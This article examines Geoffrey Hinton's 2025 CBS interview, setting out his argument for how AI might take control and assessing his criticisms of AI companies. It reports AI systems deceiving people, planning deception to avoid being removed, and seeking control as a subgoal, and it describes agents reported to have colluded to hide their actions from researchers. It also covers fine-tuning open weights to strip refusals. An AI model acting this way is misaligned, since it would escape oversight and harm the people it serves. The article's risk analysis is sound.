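# Geoffrey Hinton's April 2025 CBS Saturday Morning interview on AI risk

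## What was the April 2025 interview, and what led up to it?

On 26 April 2025 the American television programme CBS Saturday Morning aired an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's artificial intelligence possible. Hinton told the CBS journalist Brook Silva-Braga that AI might eventually take control from people. He put the chance of that at 10 to 20 percent, compared AI to a tiger cub that its owner may later have reason to fear, and accused the large AI companies of lobbying against regulation.

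*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, by CBS News, listed the heads of Google, xAI and OpenAI among those who had already voiced similar worries. Hinton's warning drew attention largely because of who he was. He had won the Nobel Prize in Physics six months earlier, and until 2023 he had worked for Google, one of the companies he was now criticising. Silva-Braga had interviewed him once before, in March 2023, when he declined to put a number on the danger.

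Hinton's main subject was takeover, meaning AI systems taking control away from people. A takeover might end in human extinction, but people could also lose control and survive. He has in mind superintelligent systems, which would be much more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, roughly matching people across intellectual tasks.

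### Hinton's career and the Nobel Prize

Hinton began graduate work on AI at Edinburgh in 1972. He wanted to build artificial neural networks, which are computer models made of simple connected units loosely inspired by brain cells. A network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Most AI researchers at the time preferred hand-written rules. In a June 2024 oral-history interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled other graduate students asking why he bothered with an approach that had already been proved to be nonsense. The field took about forty years to accept neural networks. By his account, the turning point came in 2012, when his students Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, with his help, developed the image-recognition network AlexNet. He worked half time for Google from 2013.

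The nickname "godfather of AI", which appears in nearly every headline about Hinton, comes from a research meeting he organised. He recalled in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) that he was the senior person there and kept interrupting everybody, and that his colleague Andrew Ng started using the name. He doubted that Ng meant it as a compliment.

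Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, and BNN Bloomberg wrote that he wanted to speak more freely about the risks. At Edinburgh, Hinton said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. These accounts are compatible, though his own makes the departure sound less like a protest.

In October 2024, Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University won the Nobel Prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) gives more space to the Boltzmann machine than to any other invention of Hinton's. The machine grew out of an earlier network of Hopfield's, which stores patterns such as images by giving each a low value of a quantity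 that works like energy in physics. When Hopfield's network receives a damaged image, it updates its units step by step to lower the energy until it reaches the most similar stored image. Hinton added tools from statistical physics. Training a Boltzmann machine means adjusting it until it is very likely to produce its training examples when it runs. It can then sort images into kinds or create new examples of the kind it has learned.

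In its article on the 2025 interview, CBS News tied the award to a method for predicting the next word in a sequence, which Hinton proposed in 1986. The Academy did not mention next-word prediction in its announcement. Hinton did work on this in the 1980s, and it is a closer ancestor of today's chatbots than the Boltzmann machine, which he called "a great idea that never worked that well".

Hinton joked to Silva-Braga that he had once dreamt of winning a Nobel for figuring out how the brain works, and had won one without figuring it out. He gave the background in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024. He said that in the 1980s he and his collaborator Terry Sejnowski were convinced that the Boltzmann machine's learning method must be how the brain learns. They thought it might win them the prize in medicine, and agreed to split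 the money if only one of them got it.

When the Nobel organisation phoned Hinton at a California hotel in the early hours of the day of the announcement, the interviewer asked whether the award would make a difference. According to the transcript in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he hoped it would make him more credible when he said that AI models "really do understand what they're saying".

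### The 2023 interview

Silva-Braga first interviewed Hinton on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to a programme description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. CBS (2023) gives the air date as 25 March. ChatGPT was then about four months old, and Hinton still worked for Google. Much of the coverage was about the arrival of a new technology. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI* opens with Hinton's comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution, electricity "or maybe the wheel".

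Silva-Braga asked whether AI might take off before anyone was ready for it. Hinton said that concerned him a bit. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less, and he would no longer completely rule out five. Silva-Braga then raised the fear that AGI could be massively dangerous, since nobody knows what a system so much smarter than people would do. Hinton shared the concern "a bit", then turned to politics. He was not confident that Vladimir Putin would use AI in ways that help people, and he thought Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them.

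Silva-Braga then asked for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". He introduced this as the most pointed version of the question and told Hinton he was free to laugh it off. Hinton placed the chance somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and laughed. He said he would go no further than calling it "not inconceivable", but then added that if people were sensible, they would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen. He said he was worried about a political system in which everybody needed to be sensible.

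In his full answer, Hinton declined to give an estimate. "Not inconceivable" rules out very little beyond a probability of zero. But the joke was dropped from the quotation almost immediately. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023), the network's written report from the same day, includes only the "not inconceivable" part. It also covers his worry about a handful of companies or governments gaining enormous power, and his remark that none of this would happen in the next year or two. It includes a dissent from Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's and co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who did not think current technology leads naturally to AGI. Within days people were sharing news articles built on the phrase, often without the exchange around it.

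Hinton's "not inconceivable" in 2023 and his 10 to 20 percent in 2025 are not quite comparable, because Silva-Braga's 2023 question was about extinction and the later figure is for takeover. The two answers therefore don't show how much more worried he had become.

### How CBS made and released the 2025 interview

The two men met again in early April 2025 at the Toronto offices of Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. CBS (2025) said only that the conversation took place "earlier this month", but the Daily Mail gave the date as 1 April. CBS released the material in four forms, so a quotation attributed to "the CBS interview" may come from any of them.

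CBS broadcast a short, edited segment on 26 April. The blurb for it, CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on future of AI*, reduces his message to the complaint that companies are moving too fast without enough focus on safety. CBS also put the full interview online under more than one title. CBS News presented it alongside an article as Hinton's "hopes, fears and predictions", while the YouTube title, judging from a copy of the page for CBS Mornings' *Full interview*, mentioned a prediction and warnings but no hopes.

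The brief CBS article covers the Nobel anecdote, the tiger cub, the 10 to 20 percent estimate and the criticism of the companies. It also reports the result of CBS's own enquiry to the AI labs about how much computing power they devote to safety research. It gives the benefits of AI half a sentence and does not mention jobs or cyberattacks. In CBS News' *Web exclusive*, Hinton shows Silva-Braga how he uses current AI models and asks ChatGPT some questions.

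### What Hinton talked about

The fullest written summary of the long version comes from PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. It quotes Hinton at length but misdates his Nobel Prize to 2023, so its other details may also be wrong.

Hinton said AI had developed "even faster than I thought" and gave two examples. One was AI agents, which he considered more dangerous because they carry out tasks in the world as well as answering questions. The other was reasoning. Earlier large language models, the systems behind chatbots, went straight to an answer, producing it one word at a time. Newer models first write out intermediate steps and use them as they continue, a technique researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Hinton thought this settled an old dispute. Supporters of "old-fashioned AI" had insisted that neural networks could not reason properly without logic, and he said they "were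 just utterly wrong".

PPC Land reported that Hinton now expected superintelligence within 4 to 19 years, and called this a significant acceleration since 2023. He had already given that range in December 2024, when he told Nobel Prize Outreach that a year earlier he had guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of AI smarter than people arriving in 5 to 20 years, and that his guess was now 4 to 19. The new range only subtracted the year that had passed. His expectations had still shortened since 2023, because his forecast to Silva-Braga that year was for general-purpose AI, which is easier to achieve, and he now gave about the same time for superintelligence. In the April 2025 interview, he also told Silva-Braga there was a good chance that superintelligence would arrive in ten years or less.

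Hinton was enthusiastic about AI in medicine, and described a family doctor who knows a patient's genome and all the test results of the patient and their relatives, and forgets nothing. He thought AI tutors could help people learn "three or four times as fast", because a tutor that sees exactly what a student has misunderstood can choose the right explanation. He expected AI to help design better materials for renewable energy and carbon capture, though the energy required made him sceptical of some of these schemes. He also expected productivity to rise across the economy, because almost every company wants to predict things from data.

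That last benefit also worries Hinton. He had previously been less troubled about AI replacing workers, but he told Silva-Braga that the progress of the last few years had changed his mind. "If I had a job in a call center, I'd be very worried," he said, and he then named lawyers, journalists and accountants as well. He thought higher productivity ought to let people work a few hours a week instead of 60, but he expected the extremely rich to get richer while people already struggling took on three jobs.

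Hinton was unusually concrete about cyberattacks. My Money Blog, a personal finance site, printed the transcript of his exchange with Silva-Braga on the subject. Hinton said he no longer thought Canadian banks were safe, although they are very well regulated compared with American ones, and that he wouldn't be at all surprised if an attack took one down within ten years. When Silva-Braga asked what "take down" meant, Hinton replied that if a bank held your shares and attackers sold them, your money would be gone. He had therefore spread his savings across three banks, reasoning that if one fell, the others would get a lot more serious about security. He said this was his main precaution. Elsewhere in the interview, he admitted that even he found it very hard to take the larger danger seriously.

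An international watchdog has since warned that AI-enabled hacking could wreak havoc on the financial system in general, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. The Logic also cited an IBM figure that attacks exploiting public-facing applications rose 44 percent in 2025. Hinton's forecast was more specific and concerned the fall of a whole bank within ten years, by 2035.

Hinton also wanted AI companies to spend perhaps a third of their computing power on safety research. He objected to their publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

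Hinton still put more emphasis on AI takeover than on any of the nearer dangers. He distinguishes the risk of AI itself taking over from the risks of people misusing it, and he told Silva-Braga that he did not rank takeover above the others. He dwelt on it because people had taken it for science fiction, and he hoped his reputation would help persuade them otherwise. He had given the same reason at the University of Edinburgh ten months earlier, when he said that people already recognised the other threats, while many dismissed takeover on the grounds that AI models were "stochastic parrots", stringing words together without understanding them. In his December 2024 interview with Nobel Prize Outreach, he described the misuse of AI by people as "very important and very urgent", and takeover as a longer-term problem that he wished he had started worrying about sooner.

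## How did Hinton argue that AI might take control, and where does 10 to 20 percent come from?

Hinton told Silva-Braga that people will probably soon build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and may then be unable to control it. He put the chance that this ends in a takeover at 10 to 20 percent, which is a guess and does not follow from the argument.

### The argument for a takeover

In April 2025 Hinton said there was a good chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. Ten months earlier he had told BNN Bloomberg that AI had a 50-50 chance of becoming more intelligent than people in the next 20 years. He reasoned that models get smarter just by getting bigger, since GPT-4 correctly answered many questions that the smaller GPT-3 got wrong, and he expected scientific breakthroughs to add to that. In a December 2025 CNN interview with Jake Tapper, which appears in Sozai's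 transcript *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*, he said that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months, and that AI had gone from doing a minute's worth of coding to doing projects that take an hour.

His dates are loose, though. CNN's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (August 2025) quoted him as saying that five to 20 years was a "reasonable bet" for AGI. AGI should arrive no later than superintelligence, yet he allowed more time for it in August than he had for superintelligence in April. It is safer to read him as expecting AI to overtake people within about two decades, and quite possibly within one.

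Hinton also thinks people are very unlikely to refrain from building superintelligence. In 2023 MIT Sloan quoted him calling development "inevitable" given competition between companies and between countries such as the US and China. In June 2025 he said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, according to a transcript from The Singju Post, that AI is too useful in healthcare, education and almost any industry with data for anyone to stop, and that countries that sell weapons want it for "battle robots". But he does expect governments to cooperate on keeping control of superintelligence. He told BNN Bloomberg that no country wants it to take over, and that this will force them to coordinate.

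Hinton asked Silva-Braga how many cases he knew of in which something less intelligent controls something much more intelligent, and said there are very few when the gap is big. In December 2024, he told Nobel Prize Outreach that the only good example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother. Even that example is weak, he said, because a mother is not vastly more intelligent than her baby, and it took a great deal of evolution to give the baby that control.

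More intelligent things can also manipulate less intelligent ones, so an AI could persuade people to give it what it needed, or hide what it was doing, without having to overpower anybody. Hinton told Tapper that AI had already got better at deceiving people. He said an AI that believes someone is trying to get rid of it will make plans to deceive them.

AI agents make all this worse because they act on their own answers, without a person who might first notice that something is wrong.

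Hinton has given two reasons in other interviews why an AI would want control. One is that an AI works out subgoals, intermediate aims that help it reach the goal people gave it. Almost any task is easier to finish if the AI keeps running and has more control over its surroundings, so a harmless goal could lead to a harmful subgoal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from an interview Hinton gave the Atlantic that September. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that it should get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Hinton therefore thinks greater intelligence would prevent some disasters of this kind, but it would not necessarily stop an AI from taking control, because control is often "the way to get stuff done".

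His other reason is competition. He asked BNN Bloomberg to imagine two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one acquires more data centres, learns from more data and gets smarter, so it wins. If this happened many times, the result would be something like natural selection for self-interest, even if no developer intended it. This argument is more speculative than the one about subgoals because it requires AI systems that can acquire computing power for themselves.

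By September 2026 Hinton could cite a real incident, a July attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told the Atlantic that the agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from human researchers. This fits his account of subgoals well, because the agents deceived people while pursuing a task that people had set them. But it falls well short of showing that AI would try to take control from humanity, and these agents were not superintelligent.

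Hinton relies most on the weakest part of his argument, the rarity of cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. Nearly all the familiar cases of a large gap in intelligence involve animals, and nobody designed the more intelligent animal to serve the less intelligent one. The rarity of exceptions is therefore good evidence about what happens when nobody plans the relationship, but much weaker evidence about machines whose makers are trying to keep them under control.

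### LeCun's objection and the "maternal instincts" proposal

Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher under Hinton who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Yoshua Bengio, thinks good design will be enough to keep AI under human control. On The Diary of a CEO, Hinton said LeCun believes people will always be in control because they build these systems and will make them obedient. In 2024 LeCun put the risk of catastrophe at less than 0.01 percent, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping people out.

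LeCun's side has a good argument. Animals compete for survival and status because those that competed badly left fewer offspring. An AI has no such evolutionary history. If it has no drive to dominate, making it more intelligent should only make it better at doing what people ask.

Hinton had answered the claim about design in his Nobel interview. He said people write the program that tells a neural network how to learn, but the finished system gets its structure from data, and nobody programmed that structure or knows exactly how it will work. A developer can't just add a line requiring obedience. Hinton compared training an AI to raising a child, whom you can reward and punish but influence mainly by example. He complained that developers train the big chatbots on all the data they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read.

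This is a good reply to anyone who thinks obedience is easy to build in, but it does not show that developers will fail. Parents don't program their children either, and most children turn out reasonably well. Hinton partly accepts this. He told the podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, that he didn't know whether LeCun was right, and that his own estimate rested on the idea that people still make AI and are "pretty ingenious". He and LeCun both think that design could work, but they disagree about how hard it will be and whether anyone can be confident of success in advance.

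In August 2025 Hinton based a proposal on the mother and baby, which he had earlier cited as an exception. He doubted that people could keep a much more intelligent system submissive, because it would find ways around their restrictions. He suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people once it was more intelligent than them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and that developers should aim for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

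Li's objection is serious, because the proposal is a way to survive a loss of control rather than prevent one. A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her to feed and comfort it, but she decides where it lives and what happens to it. People looked after by a motherly superintelligence might likewise be safe and still have lost control, which is what Hinton means by a takeover. He seemed to accept this in 2026, when he told the Atlantic that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside where its mission made that essential.

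The maternal instincts idea also has a practical problem, because evolution produced those instincts over a very long time and nobody yet knows how to produce a reliable equivalent in a machine. Hinton's answer is more research, and according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has called for international institutes devoted to training benevolent AI. In One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, he described a superintelligence that does not want to get rid of people as "the only hope", since he saw no chance of stopping development.

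### The tiger cub

Hinton said the best way to understand the situation "emotionally" is to think of people as being like somebody with a really cute tiger cub. Unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up, he said, they should worry. The comparison works better as an emotional illustration than as an argument. Hinton used it again in July 2025.

In Hinton's comparison, the burden of proof is on the cub's owner. The owner can't defend keeping the cub by saying it has never hurt anyone, because it isn't yet strong enough to. Similarly, the good behaviour of today's AI is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave. Hinton concludes only that the owner should worry, which is reasonable even if the cub will probably turn out to be harmless.

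But Hinton's comparison to a tiger assumes part of his answer. People know that adult tigers hunt and that evolution gave them the drives to do so, but no one has observed a superintelligence, and LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether one would have dangerous drives. Someone who agrees with LeCun could just as well compare AI to a puppy of a very large breed.

In another respect, the tiger analogy makes the problem look too easy. A tiger is stronger than its owner, but people can keep tigers in zoos because people are more intelligent and can build cages that tigers can't work out how to open. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people, so they would no longer have the advantage they use to control tigers.

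The owner of a tiger cub can also give it away, but Hinton does not think humanity will give up AI. In his version, the owner will keep the cub, so the only useful question is how to raise it.

### Where the number comes from

Hinton calls his 10 to 20 percent estimate "just a wild guess" in PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, and he did not derive it from the arguments above. He claimed expert agreement only for a far wider range. In Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he says the chance of AI becoming much smarter than people and taking over is very likely more than 1 percent and very likely less than 99 percent, and that "pretty much all the experts" can agree on that.

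Most of them probably would, but not all. LeCun puts the risk far below 1 percent, and Hinton told Bartlett that some people put it under 1 percent. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, and three said no. Larger surveys show more concern. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences, 48 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, the average answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent. Hinton's figure is therefore higher than the typical researcher's, but not unusual.

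Hinton also told Silva-Braga that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk on the 10 to 20 percent estimate. He had similarly told BNN Bloomberg in 2024 that he agreed with Musk that the threat was real, but not with much else Musk says. Their agreement adds little support to the figure, because Musk may have taken his number from Hinton.

Hinton's own estimate has been much higher than 10 to 20 percent. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. That remark appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The page omits the rest of his answer, in which he said that he didn't usually give that figure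 because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10 to 20 percent was plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Adjusting an estimate towards those of well-informed people who disagree is sensible. But it makes 10 to 20 percent partly a summary of other people's opinions, so anyone who adds it to a list of expert estimates is counting some of those opinions twice. Hinton was also more worried than the public number suggests, at least in 2024. A year later he gave Bartlett a different explanation, in which he called the figure "just gut", based it on human ingenuity, and did not mention deferring to anyone.

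### One number for several different claims

Hinton and the outlets that report on him have attached roughly the same figure to different outcomes. The best-known case is his December 2024 BBC interview. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out Humanity* reported that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades, up from his earlier 10 percent. It quoted Hinton directly only for the figure and paraphrased the references to extinction and three decades. He had already given METR the same range six months earlier.

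| Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2024 | Over 50 percent (own view); 10 to 20 percent (allowing for others' views) | "Existential threat" | None | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, for the first figure |
| BBC, December 2024 | 10 to 20 percent | Extinction | 30 years | Common Dreams |
| CBS, April 2025 | 10 to 20 percent | Takeover | None | Nolan |
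| The Diary of a CEO, June 2025 | 10 to 20 percent | AI wiping people out | None | The Singju Post |
| Talk, around July 2025 | 20 percent | Catastrophe | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| CNN, December 2025 | 10 to 20 percent | Takeover | None | Sozai |

These claims are hard to reconcile if the numbers are precise. Some takeovers might not kill everyone, and some might come after 2055, so the chance of takeover at any time should be higher than the chance of extinction by takeover before 2055. The two would be about equal only if nearly every takeover came early and killed everyone, which Hinton has not argued. More likely, he has one rough figure in mind for AI going terribly wrong and gives it however the question is worded.

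An estimate can depend heavily on the exact outcome. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a standard method for training chatbots, estimated a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period.

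The deadline also matters, because a 20 percent risk can describe either a fairly safe technology that is sure to arrive or a very dangerous one that may not arrive in time. Suppose, for illustration, that people are 95 percent likely to build superintelligence at some point, and that AI can take over only if they do. A total risk of 10 to 20 percent then means a risk of about 10.5 to 21 percent once superintelligence exists (10 and 20 divided by 0.95). The 20 percent risk of catastrophe within 20 years can imply a higher figure. Hinton's 2024 estimate gave AI a 50 percent chance of overtaking people in that time, so if only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, the risk in the cases where it arrives is 40 percent.

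The figure also depends on what people do. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to single estimates for this reason. Someone may give a high number because they believe nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because they believe people could but won't. Hinton is closer to the second position. He told Bartlett he hoped that enough smart people with enough resources would find a way to build AI that never wants to harm anyone. If governments and companies paid for that research, his estimate ought to fall.

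Hinton did not revise his 10 to 20 percent estimate in December 2025, when Tapper cited it and asked whether it was a real fear. Hinton said it was, for him and for many others in the tech world, and again named Musk.

Hinton seems not to have given a new percentage in 2026. He talked more about how a takeover could happen and how little time was left to prevent it. After speaking at a briefing for US senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year to impose safety measures. At the 2026 Digital World Conference in Geneva, he warned that it was still unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI, according to Black Belt News Network.

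## What did he say AI companies were doing wrong, and does the record bear him out?

Hinton told Silva-Braga that the big AI companies would not do serious safety research unless governments insisted on it, and that the public would have to push governments to do so. He accused the companies of lobbying against regulation and of giving safety too little of their computing power. He was disappointed that Google had dropped its pledge against weapons work, and he objected to companies publishing model weights. The evidence is strongest for the lobbying charge. Hinton has since partly changed his mind about weapons work.

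### Lobbying against regulation

Hinton said there was hardly any AI regulation, and that the big companies wanted even less "because they want short-term profits", as PPC Land quoted him.

He was right that the United States had little AI regulation. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described officials scrapping or reshaping other Biden-era policies. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but most of it did not yet apply.

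In March 2025, the month before Hinton spoke, the companies responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI as its head of global affairs, proposed that AI companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep officials informed about risks and get help with testing and security. In return, they would be protected from state laws on the security of the most advanced models. Google also wanted the federal government to override "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on such models, and to base its approach to AI applications on existing regulations.

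The companies had a reasonable argument for this. State legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills (Lehane counted 781), and complying with dozens of different laws is expensive. Fortune (2025) said the industry was right to fear this, noting that Texas and California both had bills on discrimination by AI. Lehane added that state laws might help China catch up, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

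But OpenAI asked for a voluntary programme rather than one binding federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws, which suggests that the patchwork was not its only objection.

OpenAI's earlier position on California's SB 1047 makes this look worse. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Hinton supported it. Google and Meta opposed it, as did OpenAI, which argued in August 2024 that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Seven months after opposing the bill, OpenAI asked the federal government for a scheme with no binding rules and gave SB 1047 as an example of the kind of law it wanted blocked.

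CBS News found the same pattern when it contacted the labs. All said they supported regulation in general, but they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers put forward. Hinton repeated this complaint in October 2026 on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the episode, reports him saying that big AI companies are usually happy to endorse reasonable regulation but dislike it once it turns into specific rules.

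His charge was too broad, though. Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies did not all want the same things from the Action Plan. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, asked the government to build up its own ability to test powerful models. After lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic had also concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, supported the bill.

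Hinton's explanation of the companies' motives is harder to check. They stood to gain from lighter regulation, but they may also have believed what they said about China. Hinton sounded less sure of their motives by December 2025, when he told Tapper he didn't really know what technology executives were thinking. He suspected money was part of it, but he also thought they might see AI as they see driverless cars, which will kill some people but far fewer than human drivers do. He sounded surer about the lobbying. The Daily Beast quoted him as saying that the tech lobby "seems to have got to Trump", who had signed an order that month directing his administration to challenge state AI laws.

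By late 2026 the companies were making proposals of their own. Anthropic had been circulating a federal AI bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required model evaluators to be licensed, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

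In November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The proposal goes much further than anything OpenAI asked for in March 2025, but an agreement between labs is weaker than a law because a lab can withdraw from it. "They want less" no longer describes either company well, since both now accept limits in principle. The argument is now about who would enforce them.

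### A third of computing power for safety

Hinton said companies should give "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. He did not explain why he chose that figure, but he argued that they should do much more safety research because nobody yet knows how to prevent a superintelligence from taking control. With climate change, he said, people know roughly what they would have to do. Safety researchers need computing power because they have to train and run large models to study them. A company that gives them more chips has fewer left for building its next product.

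CBS News asked the labs how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. A lab that spent close to a third would have had good reason to say so, but the missing numbers don't prove the share was small.

OpenAI made a public promise of this kind in July 2023, when it said it would spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on working out how to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, and Jan Leike led the team that was to use it. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near the promised amount.

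OpenAI's promise would have fallen well short of what Hinton wanted even if the company had kept it. The 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and AI companies have been adding more very quickly. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, for example, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

Hinton's proposal also has problems. Safety research is hard to define. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but also easier to sell, and a company could get close to a third by relabelling work it already does. Experienced researchers and good ideas may also be scarcer than chips. And a company that gave up a third of its computing power would probably fall behind rivals that did not, which is a good argument for imposing the requirement on every company at once, as Hinton wanted governments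 to do.

Companies still prefer to describe their priorities in words rather than numbers. PBS reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Outsiders could check a published share of computing power spent on safety more easily than a promise like that, if the company also said what it counted as safety work.

### Google and weapons

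In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new policy in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

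CBS News reported two months later that Hinton seemed particularly disappointed with his former employer over this. He has long called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding to.

Russia's war in Ukraine has since made him less certain. *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) quotes him telling NBC News in June 2026, "I think it's more complicated than I used to think." Hinton said Ukraine was surviving because of drones, and that it was difficult to argue that one country should do without a technology that modern warfare depends on, though he still called the situation "a mess".

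This brings him closer to Google's reasoning. If it is right for Ukraine to defend itself with AI, it is hard to see why a company in a friendly democracy must never help. But human pilots still fly most of Ukraine's drones, so the war is a better argument for AI that assists soldiers than for weapons that choose their own targets. Google's old promise ruled out both. The company could have replaced it with a narrower one covering only autonomous weapons, and Hinton's remarks on Ukraine don't justify its failure to do so.

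However, a narrower promise can hurt a company. Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its AI in autonomous weapons, and Çıtak reported that the Pentagon responded by classifying the company as a supply chain risk. Hinton told NBC that only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies, but in this case the pressure came from the company's own government, which wanted fewer restrictions.

### Publishing model weights

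Hinton compared the weights of a large model to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, so governments try to stop bombs from spreading by controlling it. Hinton thinks the cost of training protects people from misuse of AI in a similar way, because training a very large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few criminals or terrorists could afford. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) for perhaps a few million dollars. The new examples can teach the model to help with things its developer had trained it to refuse.

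Hinton said in a December 2024 interview with Nobel Prize Outreach that publishing the weights of large models was crazy. In April 2025 he criticised Meta, which had published weights for years, and OpenAI, which had just announced it would publish some.

His comparison understates the problem in one way. A government can guard or seize uranium, but people can make unlimited copies of weights at almost no cost, and a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing them can't take them back. The comparison also overstates the problem, because millions of people have peaceful uses for an AI model and hardly anyone has one for plutonium at home.

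The best argument for publishing weights is that keeping them private leaves a few companies in control of the technology. Hinton worried about a handful of companies or governments gaining enormous power when Silva-Braga first interviewed him. With published weights, a university or hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending its data to anyone. Independent researchers can look inside the model and test it without the developer's permission, which helps safety research. Another argument, which Lehane made, is that people would turn to Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing weights. He called the choice between open and closed models a false one, and wanted developers in friendly countries to build on American open models.

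Hinton's side had better evidence in 2026 than in 2025. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) attributes the rise to attackers who paired automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre also said that the attacks used no new methods and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The harm is serious, but far less than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

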